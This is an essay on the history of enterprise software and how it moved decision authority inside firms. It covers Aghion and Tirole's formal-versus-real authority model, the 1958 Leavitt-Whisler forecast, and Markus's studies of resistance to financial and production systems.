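# How enterprise software moved decision authority inside firms, and what that predicts for AI

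## Decision authority and how researchers measure its movement

Decision authority is the power inside a firm to settle a given kind of question, such as what to charge, whom to hire, how much stock to order or whether to buy a new machine. In a chain of shops, the store manager may decide the weekly order while head office decides the lease. A firm centralizes a decision when it moves authority over it up the hierarchy, usually to headquarters, and decentralizes it when it moves authority down to plants, stores, teams or individual workers. Many firms centralize some decisions while decentralizing others, so a single label rarely describes a whole company.

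Since the 1950s, managers and scholars have disagreed about whether computers centralize or decentralize decision authority. The disagreement has continued through several generations of software, and it has drawn new attention now that firms use AI systems that can place an order or screen a job applicant without a person operating them.

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, point out that a modern corporation formally vests every decision right, meaning the right to decide on an action and to take it, in its board and its chief executive's office. Top management then hands rights out through job descriptions, budgets, rules and unwritten habits. Some of these devices hand over much more than others, so two department heads who look the same on an organization chart can have different authority. One with a lump-sum budget can give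 up a new printer to pay for a week of temporary help, while one with a line budget can't, because a line budget fixes an amount for each category and forbids transfers between them.

### Formal and real authority

Suppose a purchasing manager must sign every supplier contract, and an analyst studies the bids and proposes a winner. The manager has forty contracts a week to get through and signs whatever the analyst proposes. The manager has formal authority, the official right to decide, but the analyst has real authority, which is control over what the firm does.

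The distinction in this form comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, who built a small model of it. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The two may prefer different projects, though their interests overlap. By putting in effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because some of the projects would do real damage and choosing blind is worse than trusting someone whose interests partly match hers. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. The boss's expected payoff is therefore

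*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *α* is the share of that profit she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite instead, and *g*(*E*) is what her own investigating costs her. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

For example, suppose the purchasing manager learns enough to decide one contract in five (*E* = 0.2) and the analyst nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The manager then settles 20% of contracts, the analyst settles 72%, and neither settles the remaining 8%. If a new dashboard raises the manager's *E* to 0.6, the analyst's share drops to 36%, even if the analyst works as hard as before and neither job description has changed. The analyst will probably work less hard, because a well-informed manager is more likely to overrule, so the reward for investigating shrinks as (1 − *E*) shrinks. The manager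 therefore gains control but loses some of the analyst's initiative, which is the central trade-off in the paper.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority downward while formal authority stays where it is. A boss who is overloaded or has a wide span of control, meaning many direct reports, has less time to investigate each proposal. Real authority also shifts downward when decisions are urgent or when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. Company directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it as it stands.

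The analyst in the example could be a program. A manager who approves every order a system recommends still has formal authority over orders, but most of the real authority has moved to whoever chose the system's rules.

### Why firms push decisions down, and why they pull them back

Jensen and Meckling classify knowledge by how hard it is to pass on. General knowledge, such as prices and quantities, is easy to transmit. Specific knowledge is hard to transmit, and includes the quirks of one machine, the skills of one employee, or the fact that the school across the road closes early on Friday. A store could phone in any one of these facts in a minute, but nobody knows beforehand which of them will matter, so it would have to send them all, and most would go unused. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in 1945 against central planning of whole economies.

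Firms limit how much they leave to the people on the spot, partly because those people have aims of their own. A store manager whose bonus depends on sales has a reason to order too much if the cost of waste falls on another budget. Headquarters is less exposed to this temptation, and it can also see effects that no single store manager can, such as forty stores trying to draw on the same warehouse in the same week.

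Jensen and Meckling plot the cost of poor information and the cost of conflicting aims on one graph. As a firm moves a decision right further down from the chief executive, the cost of poor information falls, at least until the right reaches the person who has the relevant knowledge. The cost of conflicting aims rises faster with each step down. The best place for the right is where one more step would save exactly as much on information as it would lose to conflicting aims. Even there, the firm will make some bad decisions because of poor information and some because of conflicting aims. The relevant knowledge isn't always at the bottom; the chief financial officer probably knows more than anyone in a plant about how much the firm should borrow. The curves are an aid to thinking and aren't based on measurements, and they make it easier to explain an arrangement afterwards than to predict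 one.

The theory allows for computers to either centralize or decentralize decisions. Technology that makes it easier to send local detail to headquarters favours centralization, while technology that makes it easier to send headquarters' knowledge to the stores favours decentralization. For example, in the 1980s the American department-store chain J.C. Penney installed a satellite television link so that buyers in New York could show goods to store managers, who then chose stock to suit local taste. Better measurement could also have either effect. Managers at headquarters who see each store's results quickly could use them to take over the ordering, or they could feel safe leaving it to the stores because they would soon notice a store that was doing it badly.

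### The steps of a decision

So far "a decision" has meant one thing that sits in one place. In large organizations it seldom does. Jensen and Meckling, following earlier work by Eugene Fama and Jensen, separate the right to initiate a proposal, to ratify it, to implement it and to monitor what happens. For software a finer division is more useful. Here is a shop's weekly order, taken apart:

1. **Gathering data:** counting what sold and what is left on the shelves.
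2. **Forecasting:** estimating next week's sales.
3. **Setting the rule:** fixing how a forecast turns into an order, for instance how many days of spare stock to hold.
4. **Choosing:** settling the quantities on this week's order.
5. **Approving:** signing the order off, or refusing to.
6. **Overriding:** departing from a quantity that the software recommends.
7. **Answering for the result:** taking the blame for empty shelves or for food in the bin.

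The owner of a corner shop handles every step of ordering stock alone, mostly without noticing the separate steps. In a chain that installs a forecasting program, the tills gather the data, the program forecasts demand, and someone at headquarters sets the rule on spare stock. The store manager still sends the order, may change it, and answers for waste.

The same person sends the order as before, but a headquarters employee can now change the recommended order in every store overnight by raising the spare-stock setting from two days to three. The store managers will take the blame if the extra milk goes off. Such choices about the rules, thresholds, access rights and defaults that a system will apply make up its configuration. Software can also move much less authority than this. If the chain had only connected its tills to a sales report for the store manager, it would have automated the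 counting and left every other step unchanged.

Four kinds of software recur in this history, and they affect different steps of a decision. A management information system (MIS) gathers a firm's operating data and reports it to managers, so it mainly affects the data-gathering step. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs finance, stock, production and personnel records on one shared database, so a plant manager and headquarters can see the same figures. Its access rights determine who may enter or approve a transaction. Predictive analytics software uses statistics or machine learning to forecast an outcome, such as demand or a machine breakdown, from past data. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and can act in other software. It could check the stock, forecast demand, choose the quantities and send the order, leaving a person to override it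 and answer for the result.

### How researchers measure it

**Survey questions** are the most direct method. A researcher asks a plant manager how much the plant may spend on equipment without approval from headquarters, and the answer is a sum of money that can be compared across plants and countries. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2009) used this question in a telephone survey of manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Interviewers were told to question extreme answers, so if a manager said zero, they asked about buying a new computer. The survey rated authority over hiring from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). To try to measure real rather than formal authority, interviewers asked managers who claimed the decision but needed a sign-off how often headquarters gave it. A plant that got its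 way 80% or 90% of the time scored a 3.

Researchers can't ask follow-up questions on a paper form, so different ways of making a decision can produce the same answer. On the draft form for the U.S. Census Bureau's *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2015), a questionnaire for American factories, respondents mark whether decisions on hiring, pay rises of at least 10%, new products, pricing and advertising are made only at the plant, only at headquarters, or at both. "Both" covers a headquarters that routinely approves the plant's price and also one that sets the price itself after consulting the plant as a formality. The form also wouldn't identify a plant manager who accepts whatever price a program recommends, since that manager would presumably mark "only at this establishment". One item does cover a separate step of a decision, namely who chose what data to collect.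 According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the 2021 round had 48 questions, including some on artificial intelligence.

Respondents also misunderstand questions. *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (Buffington, Herrell and Ohlmacher 2016) describes interviews in which Census staff listened to respondents think aloud before the survey went out. Many thought a question about whether headquarters was on the same site as the plant was asking whether the firm had moved. This matters because anyone who answers "yes" for both years skips every question about where decisions happen. The Bureau reworded the question. Respondents mostly worked in finance, and they often took "data" to mean financial data. Those who had held their jobs for less than five years sometimes gave the same answer for 2010 as for 2015. That error is especially worrying for anyone studying movement, because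 it can make a firm that changed look like one that didn't.

Job titles and payrolls do not depend on anyone's memory. Researchers can use staff records or online career profiles to count managers and estimate how many layers they form, year by year, in thousands of firms. But a title is a poor guide to which decisions a person is allowed to make. The Census staff first defined a manager as someone involved in the pay and promotion of the people who work for them. They had to loosen the definition when interviewees objected that many managers have no such say, particularly where unions are strong.

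A firm with fewer managers is not necessarily more decentralized, though commentary on "flat" companies often assumes it is. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, a study that draws on career profiles and job advertisements, separates the share of managers in the workforce from the number of layers, the span of control and the location of decision rights, and shows that these can vary independently. Two ten-person firms with five managers each can have quite different structures if one arranges its managers one above another and the other places them side by side under a single chief. If software lets each manager monitor more people more closely, a firm can also cut managers and tighten control in the same year. A retail chain that dismisses its area managers and sends every store's figures directly to head office has delayered, or removed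 a level of management, but the area managers' decisions may have moved down to the stores or up to head office. The payroll looks the same in either case.

Real firms show the same ambiguity. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat* reports Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's finding that the average number of managers between the chief executive and a division manager fell from 1.58 in 1986 to 1.15 in 1999. Chief executives were reaching deeper into their firms, a form of centralization, while the firms were also pushing decision authority further down.

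**The wording of job advertisements** comes closer to the content of the work. Researchers can search millions of advertisements for phrases that ask ordinary recruits for independent judgment or skill in coordinating with peers. A firm that starts using such phrases may be delegating more decisions. But the advertisements only describe the sort of employee the firm says it wants. Current staff may work under quite different terms, some of the wording is fashion, and firms that aren't hiring don't appear in the data.

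**Override logs** record each time a person departs from a system's recommendation. They give exact dates and quantities and, unlike the previous measures, cover actual decisions. But they don't show why a person accepted a recommendation. A store manager who accepts 98% of recommended orders may think the forecasts are excellent, may have given up arguing, or may not be reading them. The logs also miss users who get the answer they want by changing the stock count the program uses.

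Fieldwork can separate these cases. A researcher who spends months in an office sees who speaks first in meetings, who phones whom before a form goes in, and which approvals are a formality. This is probably the best evidence on real authority. But fieldwork is slow and covers only one or a few firms willing to let an observer in. It also often begins after the software has arrived, so the account of who made decisions before then relies on people's memories.

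## The 1958 forecast about computers and middle managers

In 1958 two American business-school professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, published "Management in the 1980s" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They forecast that computers would let senior executives take back many of the decisions that large firms had left to middle managers, the people who rank below the top executives and above the supervisors on the floor. Scholars tested and disputed the forecast for decades. When it appeared, there was very little to test it on. Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work*, cites an estimate that fewer than 400 general-purpose digital computers were running in 1955. By 1962 there were more than 11,000. (EDP, or electronic data processing, was the usual name for office computing.)

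### What Leavitt and Whisler expected

Leavitt and Whisler used a new phrase, "information technology", for fast computers together with mathematical methods of solving management problems and programs that might one day imitate higher-order thinking. They expected it to bring four changes:

1. The boundary between planning work and carrying it out would move up. Engineers had already taken planning away from factory workers, and specialists with computers would now take it away from middle managers.
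2. Large firms would recentralize, and top managers would do more of the planning and innovating themselves.
3. Middle management would split. Many jobs would become more routine and lose status, while a smaller number would rise into the top group.
4. The line between top and middle management would become sharper.

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993) use an hourglass to describe the firm that some writers expected, with senior managers at the top, many clerks and supervisors at the bottom, and few people in between.

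Leavitt and Whisler based their forecast on the view that most firms had decentralized because they had no choice. A manufacturer in 1955 might have had thirty regional warehouses. Nobody at headquarters could read thirty sets of stock cards every day, so each regional manager decided how much to hold and sent up a monthly summary. Once the cards go into a computer, a program can work out the orders for all thirty warehouses, and headquarters sees the same figures as the regional manager. Headquarters then relies less on the manager for both information and decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the boss's chance of being informed has gone up for thousands of decisions at once.

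Emery (1964) extended this reasoning in *The Impact of Information Technology on Organization*. A firm divides its work among units because nobody can plan all of it at once. To keep the units from constantly disrupting one another, the firm pays for buffer stocks and spare capacity, and it accepts plans that benefit one unit at another's expense. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of coordinating the units directly, so the firm can merge some of them and cut the buffers.

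### The case for more delegation

Other writers thought computers would move decisions to lower levels of the firm. In *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, Zannetos and Sertel (1970) include the engineer Jay Forrester and the IBM executive Charles DeCarlo in this group, and trace their view to social pressures, human values and the need to give individuals a reason to innovate. A more practical argument was that computers produce far more information than top managers can absorb, so firms need middle managers to interpret it.

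The sociologist Sheila Klatzky described another route in 1970, after studying 53 American state employment agencies. When a computer takes over routine work, the lowest managers have time to spare. Their superiors notice and hand down some of their own tasks, which frees the superiors' time, and the process repeats up to the top. Klatzky called this the "cascade effect".

Some advocates of delegation also argued that headquarters could safely leave decisions to managers whose results it could watch closely. Emery replied that close surveillance is a form of centralization, since a manager under it is free only to do what headquarters would have done. He proposed judging centralization by how many options the higher levels leave open. A plant scheduler who receives a monthly total for each product line can choose among a vast number of detailed schedules. If procedures and higher-level plans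 fix nearly everything, the scheduler has almost nothing left to choose, even with the same job title. Emery admitted that counting the options in a real firm would be extraordinarily hard.

Zannetos and Sertel made the forecast conditional on why a firm had decentralized. If headquarters understood the business but couldn't process all the detail, a computer would remove the obstacle and the firm would centralize. But if headquarters didn't know how one thing affected another, and local staff had to find out by experiment, a computer wouldn't remove that reason for delegating. It could also make the local experiments easier to design and analyse.

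### What researchers found in the 1960s

One of the clearest cases of centralization comes from a 1965 MIT thesis, which Myers summarizes. A maker of consumer durables ran a parts division with a home office and 25 depots, and began to computerize its stock control in 1960. Until then, clerks at each depot posted receipts and shipments daily, so the depot manager could tell a dealer at once whether a part was in stock. Under the new system, the depots sent about 80,000 cards a day to the home office by air. A program there ordered some 13,000 kinds of part and allocated them to the depots, while human buyers kept control of about 12,000 faster-selling ones. Depot managers received the totals from each day's cards at least five working days later, after the home office already had them.

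The firm cut 25 supervisory posts at the depots and added three at the home office. This closely matches what Leavitt and Whisler had described, although the firm was already centralizing for other reasons and the computer made it easier. The depot managers also benefited. Under the old system, each had suspected the others of doctoring their performance reports, and the computer made that much harder.

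A second MIT thesis, based on interviews at eight large companies, found no clear trend. Some firms had centralized production planning. In banking, however, senior officials no longer reviewed investment decisions, because analysts could rely on the computer for their data. At another company, the president had begun phoning a foreman directly about variations in a daily report, which a staff member called "over control from the top".

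Myers also reports early results from George Delehanty's study of ten large life insurers. Record-keeping had moved from field offices to the home office, but Delehanty saw no trend in where the firms made their important decisions. Where he could get figures, the number of middle managers had risen sharply even though total employment had grown slowly. Part of the increase may have been temporary, because the insurers almost never demoted managers who couldn't master the new systems. These managers kept their rank and salary, and the firms often brought in someone younger to do the job.

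By 1967 Leavitt was more cautious. Klahr and Leavitt wrote in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that middle line managers "have not been swept away" and that top managers' jobs had hardly changed. Information seemed to be moving to the centre, but it was less clear that decisions were. Some firms used their central files to make decisions centrally, while others let people at every level use the files to make the same decisions as before, or more. Klahr and Leavitt noted that it was still 1966, not 1986, and expected information systems to have larger effects later.

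Whisler found stronger support for the forecast. For a book published in 1970, he interviewed managers in 19 insurance companies and concluded that computers had reduced the number of management levels, centralized decision authority and made middle managers' work more routine. A firm can have both fewer levels and more managers, so his findings don't strictly contradict Delehanty's. But insurance was a favourable place to look for centralization. Zannetos and Sertel, discussing research on insurers by Whisler and others, point out that the product was standard, few decisions were urgent, and the companies discouraged departures from central policy. In their view, these firms had always wanted to centralize decisions but had lacked the capacity to process the data.

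They also objected to a measure Whisler had used in earlier work, the share of management salaries that goes to the highest-paid few per cent. Suppose a chief executive hands pricing and investment decisions to four division heads and raises their pay to match. Authority has moved down, but the top five people now take a larger share of salaries, so the measure shows an increase in centralization.

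### Robey's re-examination

In 1977 the information-systems researcher Daniel Robey reviewed the published studies and concluded that computers did not themselves change how much firms delegated. The same system could serve a centralized or a decentralized firm, and the firm's environment mattered more. A firm in a stable, predictable market can make most decisions centrally with or without a computer, while one whose customers and competitors keep changing has to leave more decisions to the employees who deal with them. Both will tend to use computers to reinforce the arrangement they already have. On this account, Whisler's results reflect the insurance business at least as much as the computer.

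In 1981 Robey published another study, covering eight organizations in five countries. In most of them, management support systems came with no change in formal structure and reinforced the existing distribution of authority. Where the structure changed, it usually became more centralized, so Leavitt and Whisler's expectation had some basis.

Computers might reinforce existing power because whoever already has authority usually decides which system to buy, what it will report and who may see the reports. A headquarters that commissions a sales system will probably ask for figures that compare its branches, while a branch manager with her own budget will ask for something that helps her run the branch. The weakness in the evidence is that formal structure is a poor guide to real authority. Even if the parts depots had kept every supervisor and the same organization chart, the home office would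 still have taken over much of the ordering.

### Who controls the computing

By the 1980s the findings conflicted. Attewell and Rule (1984), in *Computing and Organizations*, called the evidence "fragmentary and very mixed" and asked for comparative research on representative samples of organizations. To explain the contradictions, Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies of computers and middle management. Seven found fewer middle managers or changes that implied fewer, and nine pointed to the opposite. One shoe manufacturer, for instance, saw its clerical staff fall by 17% and its number of managers rise by more than 22% when it introduced computers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the nine studies somewhat stronger, since they covered more sectors and had more systematic designs, but did not think the count settled the question.

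They argued instead that the outcome depends on two things. The first is who controls computing decisions. Top managers who control them have reason to replace middle managers, both to save money and because middle managers can withhold or slant the information they pass up. Middle managers who control computing have reason to use it to expand, because their pay and prestige depend on the size of their units. The other is how centralized the firm's remaining decisions are, because this shapes what middle managers do all day. In a centralized firm they mostly relay information and apply rules, which software can take over. In a decentralized firm they spend more time on judgments that software can't make for them. Combining the two gives four predictions about the number of middle managers:

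| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Other decisions centralized** | Clear fall | Small rise |
| **Other decisions decentralized** | Small fall, perhaps only relative to a growing workforce | Clear rise |

In 1958, Leavitt and Whisler forecast that computers would determine where firms make decisions. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reverse this, using where a firm already makes decisions to predict how computers will affect its middle managers.

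Their first test was a natural-gas distributor they call Energy Inc. They chose it because its top managers controlled both computing and most other decisions, so it belonged in the top left of the table. They conducted fifteen interviews and checked them against company documents. The government deregulated the gas industry in 1986, and the company lost its near-monopoly and much of its profit. Between 1988 and 1991, the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155 while total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. In one department, a new system gave the head direct access to data on gas appliance manufacturing, which middle managers had handled until then. Two years later, the company laid those managers off.

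Most of the software that made the cuts possible was already running before deregulation, but top managers kept the middle managers until competition prompted them to cut jobs. The case covers one company and has no comparison firm, so it can't show how many of the jobs would have gone anyway.

In 1997, Pinsonneault and Kraemer ran a broader test, surveying 155 city governments for *Middle Management Downsizing*. More computing was associated with fewer middle managers in cities with centralized authority and more in cities with decentralized authority. The result depended mainly on who controlled computing decisions, whose interests those decisions served, and what middle managers did. This is better evidence than the review because the researchers stated the prediction before they collected the data. But a survey can't rule out that cities adding managers for other reasons also bought more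 computers. Unlike Energy Inc., city governments also don't face competitors who might force them to cut costs.

The framework helps explain several earlier disagreements. In a 1976 study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers, Peter Blau and colleagues found that computers on site at a plant were associated with decentralized decisions, while computers elsewhere, usually at head office, were associated with centralized ones. Both results follow if the people nearest the computer control it. Whisler's insurers, with their routine work and central policies, plausibly belong in the same category as Energy Inc. Delehanty's insurers fit less easily, because they also ran their computing centrally but their middle managers grew in number. The doubling-up of older and younger managers may account for some of that growth, but nobody measured how much.

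### How the forecast held up

Leavitt and Whisler were largely right that planning would move up the hierarchy for routine, well-understood decisions. Many firms moved stock control, production scheduling and accounting to central offices. Leavitt and Whisler were also right about the mechanism where headquarters had delegated only because it couldn't handle the detail.

Their claim that large firms as a whole would recentralize was wrong as a general rule. It assumed that top managers would control the computers and would want the decisions back, and in many organizations at least one of these assumptions was false. Top managers did gain a closer view of their firms. In 1989 Rule and Attewell reported, from interviews at a representative sample of 184 American firms with computers, that computing had brought closer and more precise control by management. That could count as centralization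 by Emery's definition, even where lower managers still made the decisions.

The forecast is hardest to judge on middle managers. Their numbers probably rose in the 1960s and 1970s, when the forecast implied they would begin to fall. Firms did cut them in the 1980s, and a 1988 *Business Week* article blamed computers for the loss of about two million American middle-management jobs, nearly a third of the total. These cuts fit a forecast about the 1980s, but Pinsonneault and Kraemer think that recession and foreign competition drove them and that computers made them easier. The forecast was therefore right partly for reasons other than computers, and the same doubt applies to the cuts to management layers that firms now attribute to AI. Rajan and Wulf's count of management layers shows the flattening continuing through the 1990s, but with authority moving down as well as up.

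The forecast also predicted that middle managers' jobs would become more routine, but the evidence leans against this. Whisler did find the work becoming more routine. However, a 1964 study of eight companies found that the jobs had become broader and more complex, and in a 1987 survey, 75 middle managers from 14 organizations said office automation had made their work more demanding and more interesting. People may be reluctant to tell a researcher that their jobs have become duller, so the surveys are somewhat weaker evidence.

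Hardly anyone tested the prediction that the line between top and middle management would sharpen. The nearest thing to evidence is a detail in Delehanty's report on the insurers, where running the computers had become a route into top management. One manager who had handled his company's conversion to computers soon held its third-highest post.

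## A financial reporting system that set headquarters against divisions

In the late 1970s M. Lynne Markus, a doctoral student at Case Western Reserve University, studied a firm where new software gave headquarters control over its divisions' financial data but no new formal authority over the divisions. The firm, which she calls Golden Triangle Corporation, made chemical and energy products and had sales of more than $3 billion. *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus 1980) describes the case in detail, and a 1983 article made it one of the best-known cases in research on information systems.

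### Who kept the books

Golden Triangle had four operating groups with considerable freedom over marketing and investment. Each group contained several divisions, and each division had its own accountants, who reported to the division's general manager. A corporate accounting department at headquarters prepared the accounts for the whole company. It could issue "broad policy guidelines" to the divisional accountants but couldn't give them orders.

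Until 1975 the divisional accountants recorded their transactions however they liked and sent headquarters a summary in a standard format. If something unusual had happened, they could decide how to present it before headquarters, or even their own general manager, saw the figures.

The Financial Information System (FIS) took over the summarizing. Divisional accountants now entered each transaction into a single corporate database, with a 24-digit code identifying its type and the group, division and plant it came from. The program added up the figures and sent reports to both the division and headquarters. Corporate accountants controlled the database and could search it whenever they wanted.

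Suppose a plant spends $300,000 on an emergency repair in March. Before FIS, headquarters would have seen a higher maintenance total and whatever explanation the division's accountant had prepared. With FIS, a corporate accountant could find the payment, trace it to the plant and ask the general manager about it before the division had decided what to say.

The divisional accountants also received the new reports, so they had at least as much information as before, but they lost control over when and in what form other people saw it. Markus argues that this kind of control is probably a stronger source of power than access to the information.

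### Why headquarters wanted it

The Golden Chemical Company merged with two energy firms in 1967 to form Golden Triangle. The new parent company set up corporate accounting as a layer between top management and the chemical divisions. Its head, whom Markus calls Howard, and Spade, the chief controller of the chemical divisions, both came from the chemical company. Spade had hired Howard years earlier, but the two now got on badly. Howard got all his figures through Spade. One corporate accountant told Markus that Howard wanted FIS largely to find out what the divisions were really doing. A divisional accountant conceded that "maybe there was some withholding of data on our side".

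Corporate accounting came up with the idea for FIS around 1971, and the task force that assessed the need for it came entirely from that department. In 1972 the task force bought a software package that closely matched the company's existing arrangements, with the divisions keeping their own data. Over the next two and a half years, the design team replaced the divisional databases with a single corporate one, ostensibly to use modern database techniques. So the divisions lost control because headquarters changed the package. The team asked nothing of the divisional accountants until 1974, when it needed them to start setting up the database.

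Headquarters also had ordinary business reasons for wanting the system. The company was buying and selling businesses so often that corporate accountants could hardly combine the divisions' accounts by hand. FIS did this automatically, supplied the figures for outside regulators and, as an unexpected benefit, handled the tax accounting. According to a 1972 memo, the company also had no way to see the profit on individual products or plants. A corporate accountant later guessed that FIS might never have started if the reorganization that abolished Spade's job in 1975 had come several years earlier. But the company had outgrown doing its accounts by hand and would probably have needed something like FIS anyway. The rivalry may better explain why the design gave headquarters the raw data as well as the totals.

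### Four years of resistance

FIS started in the largest division in January 1975. Officially, the other divisions could join when they were ready, but any that waited had to supply the same information by hand. All of them had joined by the end of the year.

That October, an accountant in the first division wrote a memo complaining that FIS had brought no benefit except more detailed information. The company set up a study team, which recommended technical repairs, but these went slowly. Another division kept its old ledgers alongside FIS for two years, which doubled the work of recording data. Whenever the two sets of figures disagreed, its accountants blamed FIS. They stopped keeping the ledgers only when someone took them away. Markus also mentions evidence that divisional accountants were fudging their data, but she doesn't present it.

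In August 1977 the accountant who had written the first memo wrote another, calling FIS "a system that is running people rather than people utilizing the system". A senior corporate accountant replied that the division's whole financial staff shared this attitude and would never accept FIS. Corporate accountants were delighted with FIS and surprised by the "troublemakers" in the divisions.

A second task force, this time with divisional members, began work in December 1977 and considered whether to scrap FIS. The company disbanded the task force in March 1978, when the technical repairs were finished but the question was still unsettled.

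In 1979 the two sides were still at a stalemate. Divisional accountants grudgingly used FIS for balance sheets, taxes and the company's combined accounts, but they still resisted it for managerial accounting, the internal reports that show which products make money. They already had a product-profit system that had run unchanged for almost ten years. To get the same reports from FIS, they would have had to enter every transaction under one of about a thousand commodity codes. Headquarters had gained control of the financial records but not of the reports that managers used to run the divisions.

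### Three explanations of the resistance

Markus's 1983 article, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compares three theories of why people resist a new system. Each theory implies a different remedy, so a manager who believes the wrong one may spend years on training or repairs that don't help. The textbook chapter *Case Research* (Hars, 2024) summarizes how Markus compared the theories with the events at Golden Triangle.

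| Theory | Why people resist | Remedy it implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-determined | Their personality, their way of thinking or a general dislike of change | Train them or replace them | The company moved accountants in and out of the resisting divisions, but resistance continued and sometimes grew |
| System-determined | The system is faulty or hard to use | Repair it | The company installed a larger computer and simplified data entry, but resistance continued a year later |
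| Interaction | The design takes power from some users and gives it to others | Change the design or the organization so that it no longer does | Headquarters kept the single database |

The most telling evidence against the people-determined theory comes from one accountant. He helped design FIS and championed it while in corporate accounting, but began resisting it after he moved to a divisional controller's office. His personality presumably hadn't changed. However, he had also joined the people who had to enter the data, so a faulty system or a loss of power could explain his change of mind equally well.

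The evidence against the system-determined theory is weaker than the table suggests. FIS worked badly at first. The computer was often down, reports came late, and an accountant might wait a week to learn that the system didn't recognize an account. The company fixed these faults, but producing product-profit reports in FIS remained impractical, so even an accountant with no interest in power would have had good reason to prefer the old product-profit system. The interaction theory can explain that fault, since corporate accountants had designed FIS for their own work without consulting the divisions. The two theories therefore overlap in this case, and better reports for the divisions might have ended some of the resistance.

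### The same software in two plants

Markus's second case, in *Implementation Politics* (1981), is a more controlled comparison. In 1973, a manufacturer she calls JHM put two plants into a new division. The Athens plant cast metal parts, and the Capital City plant machined and finished them. The division's manager, Jim Reason, commissioned a production planning and profit analysis system (3PA) to track stock and forecast profit across both plants.

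Reason invited both plants to help design it, and their representatives met two days a month for a year. Capital City's staff took the lead, while Athens's staff hung back, even though the designers based the production-control part on a system that Athens already used. Capital City switched to it in early 1976. Athens kept running its old program for its own decisions and updated the new one carelessly, so headquarters was planning with bad data. In early 1978 a programmer rerouted Athens's stock entries through the new database on their way to the old program, so that headquarters got its data and Athens's staff still got their old reports.

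Both plants had the same software and the same invitation to take part, so neither can explain why only Athens resisted. Inexperience with computers can't explain it either, since Athens had more experience than Capital City. Markus's explanation is that Athens had more to lose. It scrapped about 40% of what it cast and often delivered late, but Capital City had no other supplier and had to wait. Athens could avoid pressure by keeping its progress to itself, but once 3PA was running, both headquarters and Capital City could see how far behind it was. Athens also had less to gain, since it already had a computerized system and Capital City had been scheduling by hand. Markus doubts that this explains the resistance, because Athens kept resisting after headquarters added the reports it asked for.

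Markus's account of how the resistance ended is less convincing. In early 1979, headquarters sent a manager known as "the fixer" to Athens, and orders picked up at about the same time. Production controllers could no longer keep schedules in their heads, and those with the most products used 3PA the most. Markus interprets this as a gain in power, because the system helped them cope with uncertainty. A simpler reading is that the system had become useful. If every useful tool counts as a source of power, the theory can explain both acceptance and resistance, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against it.

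Markus doubts that involving users in design, a common recommendation, helps when the important choices have already been made. *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* (Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus, 2006) quotes her warning that users may resist more if they realize that consultation is only meant to make them feel heard. Her 1983 article also acknowledges that resistance can be useful, because it can stop a firm from installing a harmful system. At Golden Triangle, the complaints at least got the technical faults repaired.

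### How far the case can be trusted

Markus reconstructed both cases from interviews with designers and users, and from annual reports, training manuals and internal correspondence. The dated memos are good evidence of who complained, when and about what. The evidence on motives is weaker, because accounts of Howard's reasons for wanting FIS come largely from colleagues looking back on a years-long quarrel.

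Markus also arrived at her three explanations after she knew what had happened. In a short memoir included in a paper by Hansen and colleagues, she recalls that her first draft had no theory. The explanations emerged over perhaps a dozen revisions, after the journal's editor, Rob Kling, suggested analysing the case through rival theories. Pinsonneault and Kraemer, by contrast, stated their prediction before surveying city governments. As Hars notes, Markus also didn't test the interaction theory directly. She preferred it because it fitted her observations and the other two had failed.

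A case study of one company can show that a shift like this happens, but not how often. Later researchers did little to fill that gap. Hansen and colleagues examined 307 publications that cited the 1983 article and found that only 13 made it central to their argument and hardly any challenged it.

### How data access moves real authority

Golden Triangle had a consistent policy of decentralization when it installed FIS. Markus and Pfeffer (1981), in *Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems*, point out that 1975 was the company's most profitable year to date, so there was no crisis to justify taking authority back. They think the system met resistance because it clashed with the existing distribution of power. They contrast it with an English bank that computerized its branch bookkeeping without trouble. The branch managers' main work was attracting and controlling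 accounts, which computerization did not change.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who knows more overrules subordinates more often. FIS gave top management more information about the divisions without changing anyone's formal authority. Corporate accountants still couldn't give a general manager orders, but they could take an awkward figure to executives who could. A general manager who expects questions about a payment may also decide differently before anyone asks.

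FIS clearly shifted control over how and when a division's results reached headquarters, but Markus doesn't record any investment or pricing decision that headquarters took over because of it. The evidence from 3PA goes further, because Reason's staff began planning from its forecasts. Capital City's plant manager worried that headquarters would hold him to the forecast "piece by piece" instead of to an overall dollar figure. A manager who answers only for the total can make up for a shortfall on one part with extra sales of another. By Emery's test, which counts the options that higher levels leave open, losing that freedom is centralization.

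The people who enter the data can still keep some authority. Capital City's production controller, whom Markus calls Oscar, had held the job for twenty years and kept the plant's numbers in his head. At first he feared that salesmen would use 3PA, headquarters' new system, to see how much the plant could really make, and would ask for more than they needed. Then he realized that they would see only what he typed in, so he could still decide how much stock they knew about. He told Markus that a 500 on his screen didn't mean 500, though her two accounts of the conversation differ on whether the true figure was 100 or 1,000. FIS left less room for this because it collected individual transactions in one database, as ERP systems later did.

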